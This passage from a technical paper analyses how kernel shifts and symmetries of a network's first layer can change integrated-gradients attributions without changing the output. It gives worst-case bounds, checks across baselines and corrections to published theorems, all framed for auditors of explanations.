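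The corollary uses a more general definition that also scores mixtures of features. The score in the direction of a unit vector v is (v·G)(v·(x − x′)), which changes for almost every v when feature j moves. But an ordinary explanation scores only the n single-feature directions, and none of those scores changes. The dimension of the kernel can therefore overstate how vulnerable the attribution is to such changes, especially in image networks with many unused edge pixels.

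### When the ranking flips

In the example network, every kernel shift has the form u = s(1, −1, 1). At the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, G = (1, 2, 1), so the scores change by s(1, −2, 1) and become

(1 + s, 2 − 2s, 1 + s).

| s | Changed input | Output | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | (0, 4, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |
| 0.1 | (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) | 4 | (1.1, 1.8, 1.1) |
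| 1/3 | (4/3, 2/3, 4/3) | 4 | (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 4 | (1.5, 1, 1.5) |
| 1 | (2, 0, 2) | 4 | (2, 0, 2) |
| 1.5 | (2.5, −0.5, 2.5) | 4 | (2.5, −1, 2.5) |

At s = 0.1, the middle feature still has the highest score. Its lead disappears at s = 1/3, where 1 + s = 2 − 2s, and above that value it has the lowest score. Depending on s, the middle feature can get all of the credit, none of it, or a negative amount, while the output stays at 4.

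Any pair of features has a similar threshold. Suppose feature i scores higher than feature j, and the attacker moves the input by s times a kernel direction d. Feature j overtakes feature i when

s > (IGᵢ − IGⱼ) / (dⱼGⱼ − dᵢGᵢ),

as long as the denominator is positive. For the middle feature and the first one, this is (2 − 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

The auditor can also find the shortest kernel shift that makes two features tie. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the kernel. If the columns of K are the perpendicular unit vectors that span the kernel, then P = KKᵀ. The shortest shift that closes the gap has length

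(IGᵢ − IGⱼ) / ‖P(Gⱼeⱼ − Gᵢeᵢ)‖₂

and points along the vector in the denominator. If that vector is zero, no kernel shift can change the gap. In the example, the vector is (1, −1, 1), so the shortest length is 1/√3, or about 0.58. This is the length of the shift at s = 1/3. An auditor can compute this number for the top few features of a real explanation and compare it with the size of change that would go unnoticed.

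### Aiming for a chosen explanation

To change score i from IGᵢ to a target Tᵢ, the attacker must shift feature i by

uᵢ = (Tᵢ − IGᵢ) / Gᵢ.

The resulting vector u must also be in the kernel. In the example, the target (2, 0, 2) requires u = (1, −1, 1), which is in the kernel. The target (4, 0, 0) also has the right total, but it requires u = (3, −1, −1), which is not in the kernel. This u gives the input (4, 0, 0), where the network's output is 0.

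An explanation can have the right total and still be unreachable. The condition Wu = 0 imposes r independent equations on u, where r is the rank of W. If no entry of G is zero, the explanations that kernel shifts can reach form a flat set of dimension n − r. In the example, this set is the line that the table follows. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 16 first-layer neurons, the set has at least 768 dimensions, so the attacker has a great deal of choice if shifts can be any size. In practice, size matters because a pixel with a small Gᵢ needs a large shift to change its score noticeably.

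When the attacker can't reach the target exactly, they can look for the closest reachable explanation. Writing u = Kz makes this a least-squares problem, in which the attacker chooses z to bring (Kz) ⊙ G as close as possible to T − IG, with a penalty on the length of z to keep the shift small. G is the same for every candidate, so the attacker needs to compute it only once.

### Keeping the change within a size budget

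Simpson and colleagues (2025) pick any vector y in the kernel, multiply it by ε/‖y‖∞ so that the largest change to any feature is exactly ε, and add the result to x. With y = (1, −1, 1) and ε = 0.5, this turns (1, 1, 1) into (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). For a given ε, the choice of y determines which scores change and by how much.

Multiplying the input by a matrix makes the size of the change harder to control. Both papers use g = exp(tA) and keep the change within ε by requiring

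|t| ≤ log(ε/‖x‖ + 1) / ‖A‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, measured in the same norm as x. The bound comes from the series for exp(tA). Once we subtract the identity matrix, the remaining terms have total size at most e^(|t|‖A‖) − 1, so

‖gx − x‖ ≤ (e^(|t|‖A‖) − 1)‖x‖.

Setting the right-hand side to at most ε and solving for |t| gives the condition.

In the earlier linear symmetry example, the first column of A was (1, −1, 1) and the other entries were zero. In the ∞-norm, ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 1, and ‖x‖ is also 1. For ε = 0.5, the condition allows t up to log 1.5, or about 0.405. At that value, gx is (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), so each entry of x has changed by 0.5, the maximum allowed.

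In the 2-norm, the same change has length 0.87, and ‖A‖ and ‖x‖ are both √3. If ε is set to 0.87, the condition allows t only up to 0.234. At that t, the change has length 0.46, about 53% of ε. The condition guarantees that a change stays within ε, but it can also exclude larger changes that are also within ε.

If the kernel vector gx − x is not zero, the attacker can use the full budget more simply by computing the vector once, rescaling it to size ε and adding it to x. This does not require the logarithm.

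### How far each score can move

The formula gives the exact change for a chosen shift. An auditor usually also wants to know the worst change that any shift within the budget could cause in a given score.

Suppose that ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε. Since u is in the kernel, projecting it changes nothing, so uᵢ = eᵢ·Pu = (Peᵢ)·u. This is at most ‖Peᵢ‖₂ε. Because P is a projection, ‖Peᵢ‖₂² is its diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ. Score i can therefore move by at most

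ε√Pᵢᵢ |Gᵢ|.

A shift of length ε along Peᵢ reaches this limit. The auditor computes Pᵢᵢ by summing the squared entries in row i of K, without storing the full n × n matrix P. One explanation and one singular value decomposition give the limits for all features.

In the example, every Pᵢᵢ is ⅓. With ε = 0.1, the middle score can move by 0.1 × 0.577 × 2, or about 0.115, and each of the other scores by half as much.

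The average of Pᵢᵢ over all features is (n − r)/n, which is 0.98 for a digit classifier with 784 pixels and a first layer of rank 16. A pixel at this average has √Pᵢᵢ = 0.99, so staying in the kernel hardly limits how far an attacker can change it. With 30 measurements and the same rank, the average is 0.47, and a feature at the average can move about 68% as far as it could without the restriction. Some features may be much more or less exposed than the average. If Pᵢᵢ is zero, no kernel shift can change feature i, so its score is safe from this attack.

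These limits apply to each score separately, and a shift that moves one score as far as possible may hardly affect another. For the explanation as a whole, the greatest possible 2-norm of the change in the scores is ε times the largest singular value of the matrix formed by multiplying each row i of K by Gᵢ. In the example with ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14.

Testing a few random kernel shifts can badly understate the risk. A random shift of length ε divides its length among all n − r kernel dimensions, so the typical change in score i (its root mean square) is only

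ε√(Pᵢᵢ/(n − r)) |Gᵢ|.

With a 768-dimensional kernel, the effect of a random shift is about 28 times smaller than the worst case. Random shifts are fine for confirming that the output stays the same, but to judge the explanation, the auditor should calculate the limit or shift the input in the worst direction.

The same quantities predict the effect of ordinary noise. If every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ and the baseline stays fixed, the change in score i from the kernel part of that noise has standard deviation σ√Pᵢᵢ|Gᵢ|. The noise also has a row-space part, which can change both the output and the scores.

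If the budget instead limits the largest change to any feature, |uᵢ| ≤ ε and score i moves by at most ε|Gᵢ|. The true maximum can be smaller, because changing feature i by ε while keeping Wu = 0 may require changing another feature by more than ε. Linear programming finds the exact maximum by maximising uᵢGᵢ and then −uᵢGᵢ, subject to Wu = 0 and |uⱼ| ≤ ε for every j. In the example with ε = 0.1, the middle score can move by 0.2 and the others by 0.1.

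### The 2025 paper's bound does not shrink with the change

Simpson and colleagues give a bound of their own, Proposition 5.8. If F has Lipschitz constant L and no feature changes by more than ε, their bound on the change in any IG score is

(2‖x − x′‖₂ + ε√n)L.

The inequality is correct, but the bound remains large when ε is tiny. The proof bounds the size of each explanation separately and adds the two bounds, without using the fact that the two inputs are close. As ε goes to zero, the bound approaches 2‖x − x′‖₂L, even though the scores don't change when the input is unchanged.

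The example shows how loose this can be. The distance from the zero baseline to (1, 1, 1) is √3. The example network has no single Lipschitz constant for all inputs, because its gradient grows without limit, but the gradient's norm on the path is at most √24, or about 4.9. Taking that as L with ε = 0.1, we get

(2 × 1.73 + 0.1 × 1.73) × 4.9 ≈ 17.8.

The largest change a kernel shift within this budget can actually make is 0.2. The bound is 89 times as large and more than four times the total of the original scores.

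For kernel shifts, the first term in the bound is unnecessary. In the direction of a unit vector v, the score changes by (v·u)(v·G), which is at most ε√n L because ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε√n and ‖G‖₂ ≤ L. For an ordinary single-feature score, the limit is εL because |uᵢ| ≤ ε. In the example this gives 0.49, which is more than the true 0.2 but goes to zero with ε. The 2025 paper concludes that a multiple of ε bounds the effect of an attack. Proposition 5.8 does not prove this, but the argument here does for kernel shifts and for the linear symmetries in P_W, since these also add a kernel vector to the input.

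Proposition 5.8 also covers attacks that change the average gradient, say from G to G̃. Their effect is

IG(x̃) − IG(x) = (x̃ − x) ⊙ G + (x̃ − x′) ⊙ (G̃ − G).

F being Lipschitz does not guarantee that the second term is small, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump between nearby points. If the gradient is also Lipschitz, with constant β, each entry of G̃ − G is at most β‖x̃ − x‖₂/2 in absolute value, and the whole effect again shrinks with the change in the input.

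### Valid ranges and stored images

So far, the features could take any value, but pixels have a fixed range, and a kernel shift may push them outside it. If the example network's features had to stay between 0 and 1, the input (1, 1, 1) would have no valid kernel shift, because a positive s raises the first and third features above 1 and a negative s raises the middle one above 1. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), however, s can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and the ranking flips once s exceeds 1/6.

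Clipping the values back into range usually takes the shift out of the kernel, so the output can change. For example, clipping (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) to (1, 0.5, 1) lowers the output from 4 to 2.25.

For digit images with pixels between 0 and 1, Simpson and colleagues set ε = 1 and note that a larger change would take a pixel outside the greyscale range. A smaller change can too, since subtracting 0.1 from a black pixel gives −0.1. Their procedure for kernel shifts scales the shift to ε without checking that the result stays in range, so an auditor should check this separately or add the condition 0 ≤ xⱼ + uⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel to the linear program above.

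Alternatively, the auditor can change only the grey pixels, those strictly between black and white, since a small shift can move them either way. If there are m grey pixels and the first layer has k neurons, Wu = 0 gives k equations in m unknowns, so at least m − k independent shifts satisfy it. An image with 100 grey pixels has at least 84 such shifts when the first layer has 16 neurons. With 512 neurons, this count doesn't guarantee any, although there may still be valid shifts that lighten black pixels or darken white ones.

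In tabular data, counts must be whole numbers, and some measurements, such as the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus, depend on each other. A kernel shift that raises the radius and lowers the perimeter can produce an impossible shape even if both values stay within their normal ranges.

Saving an image in the ordinary 8-bit format rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, these levels are about 0.0039 apart, so rounding can move a pixel by up to 0.002. If the original pixels were already on these levels, rounding removes any smaller shift, so a shift spread evenly over 784 pixels needs a 2-norm of more than about 0.055 to change the saved image.

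Larger shifts remain, but they are generally no longer exact kernel shifts. The example network is an exception, because shifting its features by (1, −1, 1) levels leaves both sums unchanged. Trained weights rarely allow a whole-number pattern like this.

If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.002 and 0.002, each has a standard deviation of about 0.0011. A first-layer sum with weight vector w then changes by roughly 0.0011‖w‖₂. This usually won't change the predicted class, but F(x̃) will no longer exactly equal F(x). An attacker can avoid this problem by altering the numbers just before they enter the network, but that isn't possible if they have to upload an image file.

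### Telling rounding error from a mistake

Even without saving the image, a computer does not compute Wu as exactly zero. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so the two outputs may differ in the last few. To check whether rounding explains the difference, the auditor can repeat the whole test in double precision, including the calculation of the kernel. The rounding unit is then about 500 million times smaller, and for a true kernel shift the difference should shrink accordingly. If it hardly changes, the shift is not in the kernel. A likely cause is that the auditor left out a rescaling step before the first layer.

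The auditor can also check the scores against the formula by computing IG at x and x + u with the same baseline and number of steps, then comparing the difference with u ⊙ G, using the approximate G from the same calculation. The two should agree to within rounding error even with few steps. In a ReLU network, they may disagree slightly if a neuron's input is so close to zero at some point on the path that rounding switches the neuron on or off. A large disagreement means that the baseline moved with the input, that the network varies randomly between runs (for example, because dropout is still on), or that u is not a kernel direction.

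Some discrepancy is normal with near-symmetries. Adding 0.01(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) to the example network's output changes G to (1.01, 1.99, 1.01). A shift of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) then changes the scores by (0.505, −0.995, 0.505). These changes sum to 0.015, which is exactly the change in the output. The formula still holds exactly because the added term has a constant gradient. In general, a near-symmetry also changes G slightly, so the auditor should compute the new explanation directly and use u ⊙ G only as an estimate.

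## Checking which baselines the construction works for

The formula for predicting the new scores assumes that the baseline stays fixed while the input moves. Kernel shifts fail to give adversarial examples for integrated gradients at some fixed baselines and at some baselines that move with the input. An orthogonal member of P_W (a rotation or reflection) can give one at a baseline of zero. These results correct two broader claims that Simpson and colleagues made in 2024, that kernel shifts work at any baseline and that the orthogonal members of P_W work at any baseline except zero. Most of the counterexamples below use the example network, and none appear in either of their papers.

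### The identity behind both claims

The two claims rest on one identity, which uses scores for mixtures of features as well as for single ones. For a unit vector v, the score is

IG_v(x, x′, F) = (v·G)(v·(x − x′)).

If v = eᵢ, this is the ordinary score of feature i. Now write g·F for the network that first undoes g and then applies F, so that g·F has the same output at gx as F has at x. For an orthogonal matrix g,

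IG_gv(gx, gx′, g·F) = IG_v(x, x′, F).

The score stays the same if we transform the input, the baseline, the network and the measuring direction together. The matrix g maps the straight line from x′ to x onto the straight line from gx′ to gx, so the displacement becomes g(x − x′). By the chain rule, the average gradient becomes gG. Since g is orthogonal, it preserves dot products, so gv·gG = v·G and gv·g(x − x′) = v·(x − x′).

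For a translation by u, the displacement and the average gradient don't change at all, so the direction can stay as it is:

IG_v(x + u, x′ + u, u·F) = IG_v(x, x′, F).

If the transformation is an input symmetry, the transformed network is the same function as F. Moving only the input then has the same effect as moving only the baseline the other way:

IG_v(x + u, x′, F) = IG_v(x, x′ − u, F)

IG_v(gx, x′, F) = IG_gᵀv(x, gᵀx′, F).

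Simpson and colleagues derive both equations, though the one for g has a misplaced transpose on the direction, which makes no difference for a reflection. They then state without argument that the right-hand side differs from the original score. It often does, but two baselines can give the same scores.

### Kernel shifts at a fixed baseline

With a fixed baseline, a kernel shift adds u ⊙ G to the scores, so it changes the explanation exactly when uᵢ and Gᵢ are both nonzero for some feature i. The changes sum to zero, so if one score changes, at least one other must change too.

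In the example network, G is easy to find for any baseline. The gradient is linear in the input, so its average along a line is its value at the midpoint. For the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (1, 0, 0), the midpoint is (1, 0.5, 0.5) and G = (1, 2.5, 1.5). The displacement is (0, 1, 1), so the scores are (0, 2.5, 1.5). A kernel shift with s = 0.5 changes them by (0.5, −1.25, 0.75), which gives

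(0.5, 1.25, 2.25).

Both lists add up to 4, the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The middle feature has the highest score before the shift and the third feature has the highest score after it, so the attack works at this baseline.

The construction fails at the baseline (−1, −1, −1). The midpoint is then (0, 0, 0), where the gradient is zero, so G = (0, 0, 0). All three scores are therefore zero before and after a shift of any size. They still add up to the correct total, which is zero because the network's output is 4 at both the input and the baseline.

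For the input (1, 1, 1), the construction fails exactly when the baseline's two sums are both −2. These baselines form the line through (−1, −1, −1) in the direction (1, −1, 1). A baseline drawn at random from a box would almost never land on that line.

Failing baselines can be much more common in a ReLU network, because its output can be flat over a whole region. Take

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

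whose kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1). The output is 1 wherever the two features add up to at least 1. At the input (1, 1), any baseline in that region gives G = (0, 0), so no kernel shift can change the scores. A white baseline, (1, 1), is in the region. A black baseline, (0, 0), is not, and it gives G = (½, ½). A shift of (0.2, −0.2) then changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). An auditor who tested only the white baseline would wrongly conclude that IG resists kernel shifts on this network.

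A shift that changes only a feature whose column in W is zero fails at every baseline, so an auditor should check that the chosen u changes at least one feature with a nonzero column before judging a baseline.

### Reflections do change the scores at a zero baseline

A matrix always sends the zero vector to itself. If x′ = 0, the equation for moving only the input becomes

IG_v(gx, 0, F) = IG_gᵀv(x, 0, F).

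The baseline is the same on both sides, which is presumably why Simpson and colleagues concluded that the attack fails there. But the measuring direction has changed from v to gᵀv, and an ordinary heatmap uses one fixed direction for each pixel.

For the example network, the only orthogonal matrix in P_W besides the identity is the reflection

g = I − (2/3)uuᵀ, with u = (1, −1, 1).

It sends (1, 1, 1) to (1/3, 5/3, 1/3) and leaves the output at 4. With a zero baseline, G is (1, 2, 1) for both inputs. The scores therefore change from (1, 2, 1) to

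(1/3, 10/3, 1/3).

The middle feature's share of the total rises from one half to five sixths, so the ordinary explanation clearly changes at the one baseline where the 2024 paper rules out such a change.

The identity still holds. For v = e₁, the reflected direction is ge₁ = (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). At the original input, the score in this direction is

(1/3 + 4/3 − 2/3) × (1/3 + 2/3 − 2/3) = 1 × 1/3 = 1/3,

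which is exactly the first feature's score at the reflected input. The two explanations agree only if we measure the original one along mixtures of features that no user would see in the heatmap.

The same agreement holds at every baseline that g fixes, not just zero, and every orthogonal symmetry in P_W fixes every point in the row space. For example, the baseline (1, 1, 0) is in the row space. With this baseline, G = (1.5, 3.5, 2), and the scores are (0, 0, 2) at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 7/3, 2/3) at the reflected input. Both lists add up to 2, but the third feature has all the credit before the reflection, and the middle feature has the most afterwards.

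The test for ordinary scores is therefore the same as for a kernel shift. At a fixed baseline, the scores change by (gx − x) ⊙ G, because gx − x is in the kernel. The attack fails if this product is zero, for instance because g leaves the input unchanged. The reflection leaves the input (1, 2, 1) unchanged because it lies in the row space.

The rotations and reflections in P_W also preserve the length of the input's kernel part q, so they can move the input by at most 2‖q‖. At (1, 1, 1), q has length 0.58, and the reflection moves the input by the maximum, 1.15. Kernel shifts have no such limit, so they can change an input with a small kernel part much more than any orthogonal matrix in P_W can.

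### What the 2025 theorems assume

In 2025 Simpson and colleagues added a condition that in effect replaces "any baseline" with "almost every baseline". Their Theorem 5.5 applies to attribution methods that satisfy the transformation identity and to symmetries g that combine an orthogonal member of P_W with a kernel shift. They assume that, for an input x, the pairs of a direction v and a baseline x′ that give the same score in direction v at x and gx form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen pair has probability zero of giving equal scores. Under this assumption, gx is an adversarial attack for every such g except the identity.

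This conclusion is too strong for an ordinary explanation, which uses only n feature directions and may use a single baseline, such as black. Those few pairs of direction and baseline can all be exceptions, because the exceptions form a set of measure zero. For example, suppose we add a fourth feature that the example network never reads, then shift that feature. The score changes for almost every pair of direction v and baseline x′, so the assumption holds, but none of the four ordinary feature scores changes at any baseline.

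Simpson and colleagues argue in a remark that the assumption will hold in practice. The pairs (v, x′) form a space of 2n − 1 dimensions, and requiring two scores to be equal imposes one equation, which generally leaves at most 2n − 2 dimensions. The argument fails for functions that are flat over a region. In the two-feature ReLU network at the input (1, 1), the scores are equal for every direction v and every baseline x′ in the flat half of the plane, and these pairs form a set of positive measure.

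A version of the claim holds for networks with smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid. These networks are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is nonzero almost everywhere. For a fixed input x, Gᵢ is an analytic function of the baseline, so it is either zero for every baseline or nonzero for almost every baseline. If it were zero for every baseline, the average slope with respect to feature i would be zero on every line segment that starts at x. The slope itself would then be zero everywhere, so the network would not use feature i.

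In an analytic network, therefore, a kernel shift that changes at least one feature the network uses will change the ordinary scores at almost every fixed baseline. The example network is a polynomial and so analytic, which explains why the construction fails there only on a line of baselines. The result does not guarantee that the construction works at a particular baseline, so an auditor has to compute G at the baseline in use.

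Corollary 5.7 of the 2025 paper applies the theorem to IG and extends it from orthogonal matrices to all of P_W, combined with kernel shifts. But it drops the measure-zero assumption, which makes the corollary false as written. The baseline (−1, −1, −1) is a counterexample for the input (1, 1, 1). The reflection applied to (1, 2, 1) is another, because it leaves that input unchanged, so the explanation must also stay the same.

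The extension to all of P_W relies on Theorem 5.4, whose proof has a gap. Any invertible matrix can be written as Q exp(S), where Q is orthogonal and S is symmetric. Here exp(S) stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes. Simpson and colleagues prove the identity for exp(S) only when the measuring direction v lies along one of these axes, but the last step of their proof uses it for every v.

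A linear function is enough to show that this step fails. Let F(z) = z₁, with the input (1, 0) and a zero baseline, so the scores are (1, 0). Now apply the symmetric matrix

```
g = [ 2  1 ]
    [ 1  1 ]
```

which has positive eigenvalues and so has the form exp(S). It sends the input to (2, 1) and leaves the baseline at zero. The transformed network is z₁ − z₂, which still gives 1 at the transformed input. Its scores are (2, −1). Here Q is the identity, so Theorem 5.4 would require the first feature's score to stay at 1.

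For a general invertible matrix, the correct version is

IG_v(gx, gx′, g·F) = (g⁻¹v·G)(gᵀv·(x − x′)).

The gradient is measured along g⁻¹v and the displacement along gᵀv. These vectors are equal for every v only if g is orthogonal. If g rescales each feature separately and v = eᵢ, the vectors are different multiples of eᵢ, and the scaling factors cancel. Changing a measurement from centimetres to millimetres therefore leaves its IG score unchanged, provided that the baseline and the network's weights change to match.

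Despite the gap, the non-orthogonal members of P_W can still change IG's attributions. Each such member g adds a kernel vector to the input, so at a fixed baseline the ordinary scores change by (gx − x) ⊙ G, and the same test applies.

### Baselines that move with the input

Software often computes the baseline from the input. Suppose that a kernel shift u moves such a baseline by d. If d is also in the kernel, the first-layer sums along the path stay the same, so G does not change. The displacement changes by u − d, and the scores change by

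(u − d) ⊙ G.

If d isn't in the kernel, G usually changes as well, and the baseline's output and the total of the scores may also change. An auditor then has to recompute the explanation, because multiplying by the old G is no longer enough.

Simpson and colleagues list four common baselines: zero, the point farthest from the input, a uniform random baseline, and the input plus Gaussian noise. They say kernel shifts work for all four. Their derivation uses the same baseline x′ before and after the shift, which is wrong for a Gaussian baseline recomputed from each input.

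If the noise is n, the baseline moves from x + n to x + u + n, so d = u and the change in the scores is zero. For instance, if n = (0, −1, −1), the baseline for (1, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 0), which gives the scores (0, 2.5, 1.5). After a kernel shift with s = 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) and the baseline is (1.5, −0.5, 0.5). The displacement is still (0, 1, 1) and G is still (1, 2.5, 1.5), so the scores are the same. The attack changed the scores when the baseline stayed at (1, 0, 0), but it has no effect when the baseline moves with the input.

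The cancellation is exact only if the software does not alter the Gaussian baseline. If it redraws or clips values outside the valid range, the baseline may not follow the input exactly, and some of the attack's effect can return. Simpson and colleagues require the baseline to stay within the data distribution, and note that it approaches the uniform baseline as the noise grows. A Gaussian baseline with small noise is therefore less vulnerable to kernel shifts than one with noise so large that the input hardly matters.

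The farthest-point baseline requires a bounded input set, because an unbounded set has no farthest point. If every feature must lie between 0 and 1, the farthest point in the 1-norm or 2-norm has a 0 where the input is above ½ and a 1 where it is below. Shifts too small to move a feature across ½ don't change this baseline. At the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the scores are (0.36, 0.72, 0.36). A kernel shift with s = 0.05 changes the scores to (0.39, 0.66, 0.39), which matches the fixed-baseline formula.

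With s = 0.2, the input becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.8). The middle feature is now below ½, so the baseline changes to (0, 1, 0). The scores become (0.88, −1.32, 0.88), whereas a fixed zero baseline would give (0.48, 0.48, 0.48). The network's output is still 1.44, but the scores now add up to 0.44 because the output at the new baseline is 1.

A blurred copy of the input is another common choice, though the 2024 paper doesn't discuss it. Suppose that the blur replaces each of the three features by the average of itself and its neighbours, repeating the end values at the edges. Blurring (1, 1, 1) changes nothing, so all the scores are zero. After a shift with s = 0.5, the blurred copy of (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) is (7/6, 7/6, 7/6), and the scores are about

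(0.72, −2.89, 0.72).

The output at the input is still 4, but the output at the baseline has risen from 4 to 5.44, so the total of the scores has fallen from 0 to −1.44. An auditor would notice this change by comparing the totals before and after the shift. A check that each total equals the output at the input minus the output at its baseline would pass both times.

How much a blurred baseline moves depends on the pattern of the shift. Blurring largely removes a fine pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so the baseline barely moves and the attack works much as it does with a fixed baseline. Blurring leaves a broad, smooth pattern almost unchanged, so the baseline moves with the input and most of the attack's effect cancels.

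"Average baseline" can mean several things. It can be the average of the training images, which is fixed. It can also be the average brightness of the image being explained. In that case, adding u to the image shifts every pixel of the baseline by the mean of u, which is zero if the entries of u sum to zero. Software can also compute IG with many training examples as baselines and average the results. The scores then change by u ⊙ Ḡ, where Ḡ is the average of G over those baselines.

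| Baseline | What a kernel shift u does to it | Effect on the ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Change by u ⊙ G |
| Farthest point | Nothing, until a feature crosses the middle of its range | Change by u ⊙ G; after a crossing, the total can change too |
| Uniform, same draws | Nothing | Change by u ⊙ Ḡ |
| Uniform, new draws | Nothing systematic | Change by u ⊙ Ḡ on average, plus sampling noise |
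| Input plus Gaussian noise, same draws | Moves it by u | No change |
| Input plus Gaussian noise, new draws | Moves it by u | Sampling noise only |
| Input plus Gaussian noise, kept within range | May move it by something other than u | Can change |
| Blurred input | Moves it by the blurred u | Usually change, often with a different total |
| Average of the training data | Nothing | Change by u ⊙ G |
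| The input's own average | Moves every feature by the mean of u | Usually change; by u ⊙ G if u adds up to zero |
| Many training examples, results averaged | Nothing, if the examples stay the same | Change by u ⊙ Ḡ |

The changes listed in the table as u ⊙ G or u ⊙ Ḡ can still be zero. Averaging can make u ⊙ Ḡ zero even if each G is nonzero, because positive and negative slopes may cancel.

### Random baselines need a repeat-run control

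With a random baseline, explaining the same input twice gives two different results. A comparison of one run before the shift with one run after it can therefore show a difference that has nothing to do with the shift. The auditor needs to know how large this ordinary variation is:

1. Explain the unchanged input many times with new random draws, and record how much each score varies.
2. Explain the original and shifted inputs with the same draws. For a Gaussian baseline, this means reusing the noise, not the finished baseline.
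3. Repeat the comparison with new draws, and check whether the average difference is larger than the variation from the first step can explain.

Suppose each baseline value in the example network is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The first feature's score then has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the difference between two independent runs on the same input has a standard deviation of 0.63. A kernel shift with s = 0.1 raises the score by only 0.15 on average, so a single pair of runs would give the auditor almost no evidence of the shift. If each run averages 200 draws, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.045, and the auditor can detect the rise. If the auditor uses the same draw before and after the shift, one draw is enough, because the score always rises by between 0.1 and 0.2.

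For a Gaussian baseline without clipping, any apparent effect disappears with more draws. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the first score has a standard deviation of about 1.02, and the difference between two runs on the same input has a standard deviation of about 1.44. A change of that size after a kernel shift is only sampling noise, even if it stands out on a heatmap. The auditor can confirm this by using the same noise for both explanations, which should then agree to within rounding error.

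### Symmetries built into the network

Designers often build symmetries into a network, for example so that a picture gets the same label wherever the object appears. Crabbé and van der Schaar ask when attributions respect these symmetries. For a heatmap, they want an equivariant explanation, one that transforms the same way the input does.

IG is provably equivariant if each symmetry permutes the features and leaves the baseline unchanged. Applying a symmetry to the input then permutes the gradient and the displacement from the baseline in the same way. The scores are the entry-by-entry product of these two, so they are permuted in that way too. The proof also covers the approximation of IG that sums over finitely many points, and the simpler method that multiplies the input by the gradient.

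Swapping x₁ and x₃ doesn't change the example network's output or a zero baseline. With the zero baseline, the scores are (1, 2, 0) at (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) at (0, 1, 2), so they swap along with the features. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), which the swap does change, the scores are (0.5, 2.5, 0) at the first input and (−1.5, 2.5, 2) at the second. An equivariant explanation would give (0, 2.5, 0.5) at the second input.

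Crabbé and van der Schaar measure such failures with an equivariance score. For each symmetry, they compute the cosine similarity between the explanation of the transformed input and the transformed explanation of the original, then average over the symmetries. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. In the example with baseline (1, 0, 0), the cosine similarity is about 0.80 for the swap and 1 for the identity, so the score is 0.90. The score is high even though the first feature's attribution is −1.5 when it should be 0, because the identity is one of only two symmetries and raises the average. It therefore helps to look at the individual similarities too.

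They tested attribution methods on networks for heart recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and images. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which rely on random baselines, were not reliably equivariant. They recommend using a baseline that the symmetries leave unchanged. They also remark that the result for IG extends to Expected Gradients, which averages IG over a distribution of baselines. For this to follow, the symmetries must leave either each baseline or the distribution as a whole unchanged. In the second case, an average over finitely many random draws is generally only approximately equivariant.

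This advice does not solve the problem of kernel shifts, because adding a nonzero vector u to a baseline always changes it. The matrices in P_W leave the zero baseline unchanged, but they generally don't permute the features. The example network's reflection g = I − (2/3)uuᵀ leaves the list (1, 2, 1) unchanged, so an equivariant explanation would still be (1, 2, 1) after the reflection, but IG gives (1/3, 10/3, 1/3). An invariant baseline and an orthogonal matrix therefore don't guarantee that IG is equivariant, although an orthogonal matrix is enough for the plain gradient.

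Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose making an explanation invariant by averaging it over all the symmetries, which they assume form a finite group. Kernel shifts form an infinite group with no uniform distribution over it, so this average has no direct counterpart here. Even for a finite group, we have to undo each symmetry on its heatmap before averaging, or the highlighted regions will be spread over all the positions to which the symmetries move the object.

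Their results for permutations depend on the symmetry being exact. They also tested convolutional networks that were almost invariant to shifts only because their training data included shifted examples. Shifting the input barely changed the predictions, but the attributions lost much of their equivariance. Gradient-based scores depend on a function's slopes, which can be quite different for two functions with nearly equal values. An auditor should therefore test the explanation separately, even when a transformation barely changes the output.

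### Constant shifts absorbed by a bias

Kindermans, Hooker, Adebayo and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied a related problem in which the network changes as well as the input. They add the same constant vector m to every input and change the first layer's bias from b to b − Wm to compensate. The new network gives the same output for each shifted input as the old network gave for the original input. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite the work as evidence that attributions can depend on constant shifts that don't affect the prediction.

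The identity for translations implies that IG's scores stay the same if the baseline moves by m along with the data. If the baseline stays at x′, the scores equal those of the original network with the baseline x′ − m.

Take m = (1, 1, 1) in the example network. The new network is

F₂(z) = (z₁ + z₂ − 2)(z₂ + z₃ − 2),

and the input (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 2), where the output is still 4. If the baseline moves from zero to (1, 1, 1), the scores remain (1, 2, 1). If it stays at zero, they become (0, 0, 0). This is the same calculation as in the original network with the baseline (−1, −1, −1), where no kernel shift could change the scores.

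A kernel shift is a constant shift that needs no compensating change to the bias. If m is in the kernel of W, then Wm = 0, so the original and shifted inputs can go through the same network. Kindermans and colleagues can shift the input by any vector m, but they then compare explanations from two networks.

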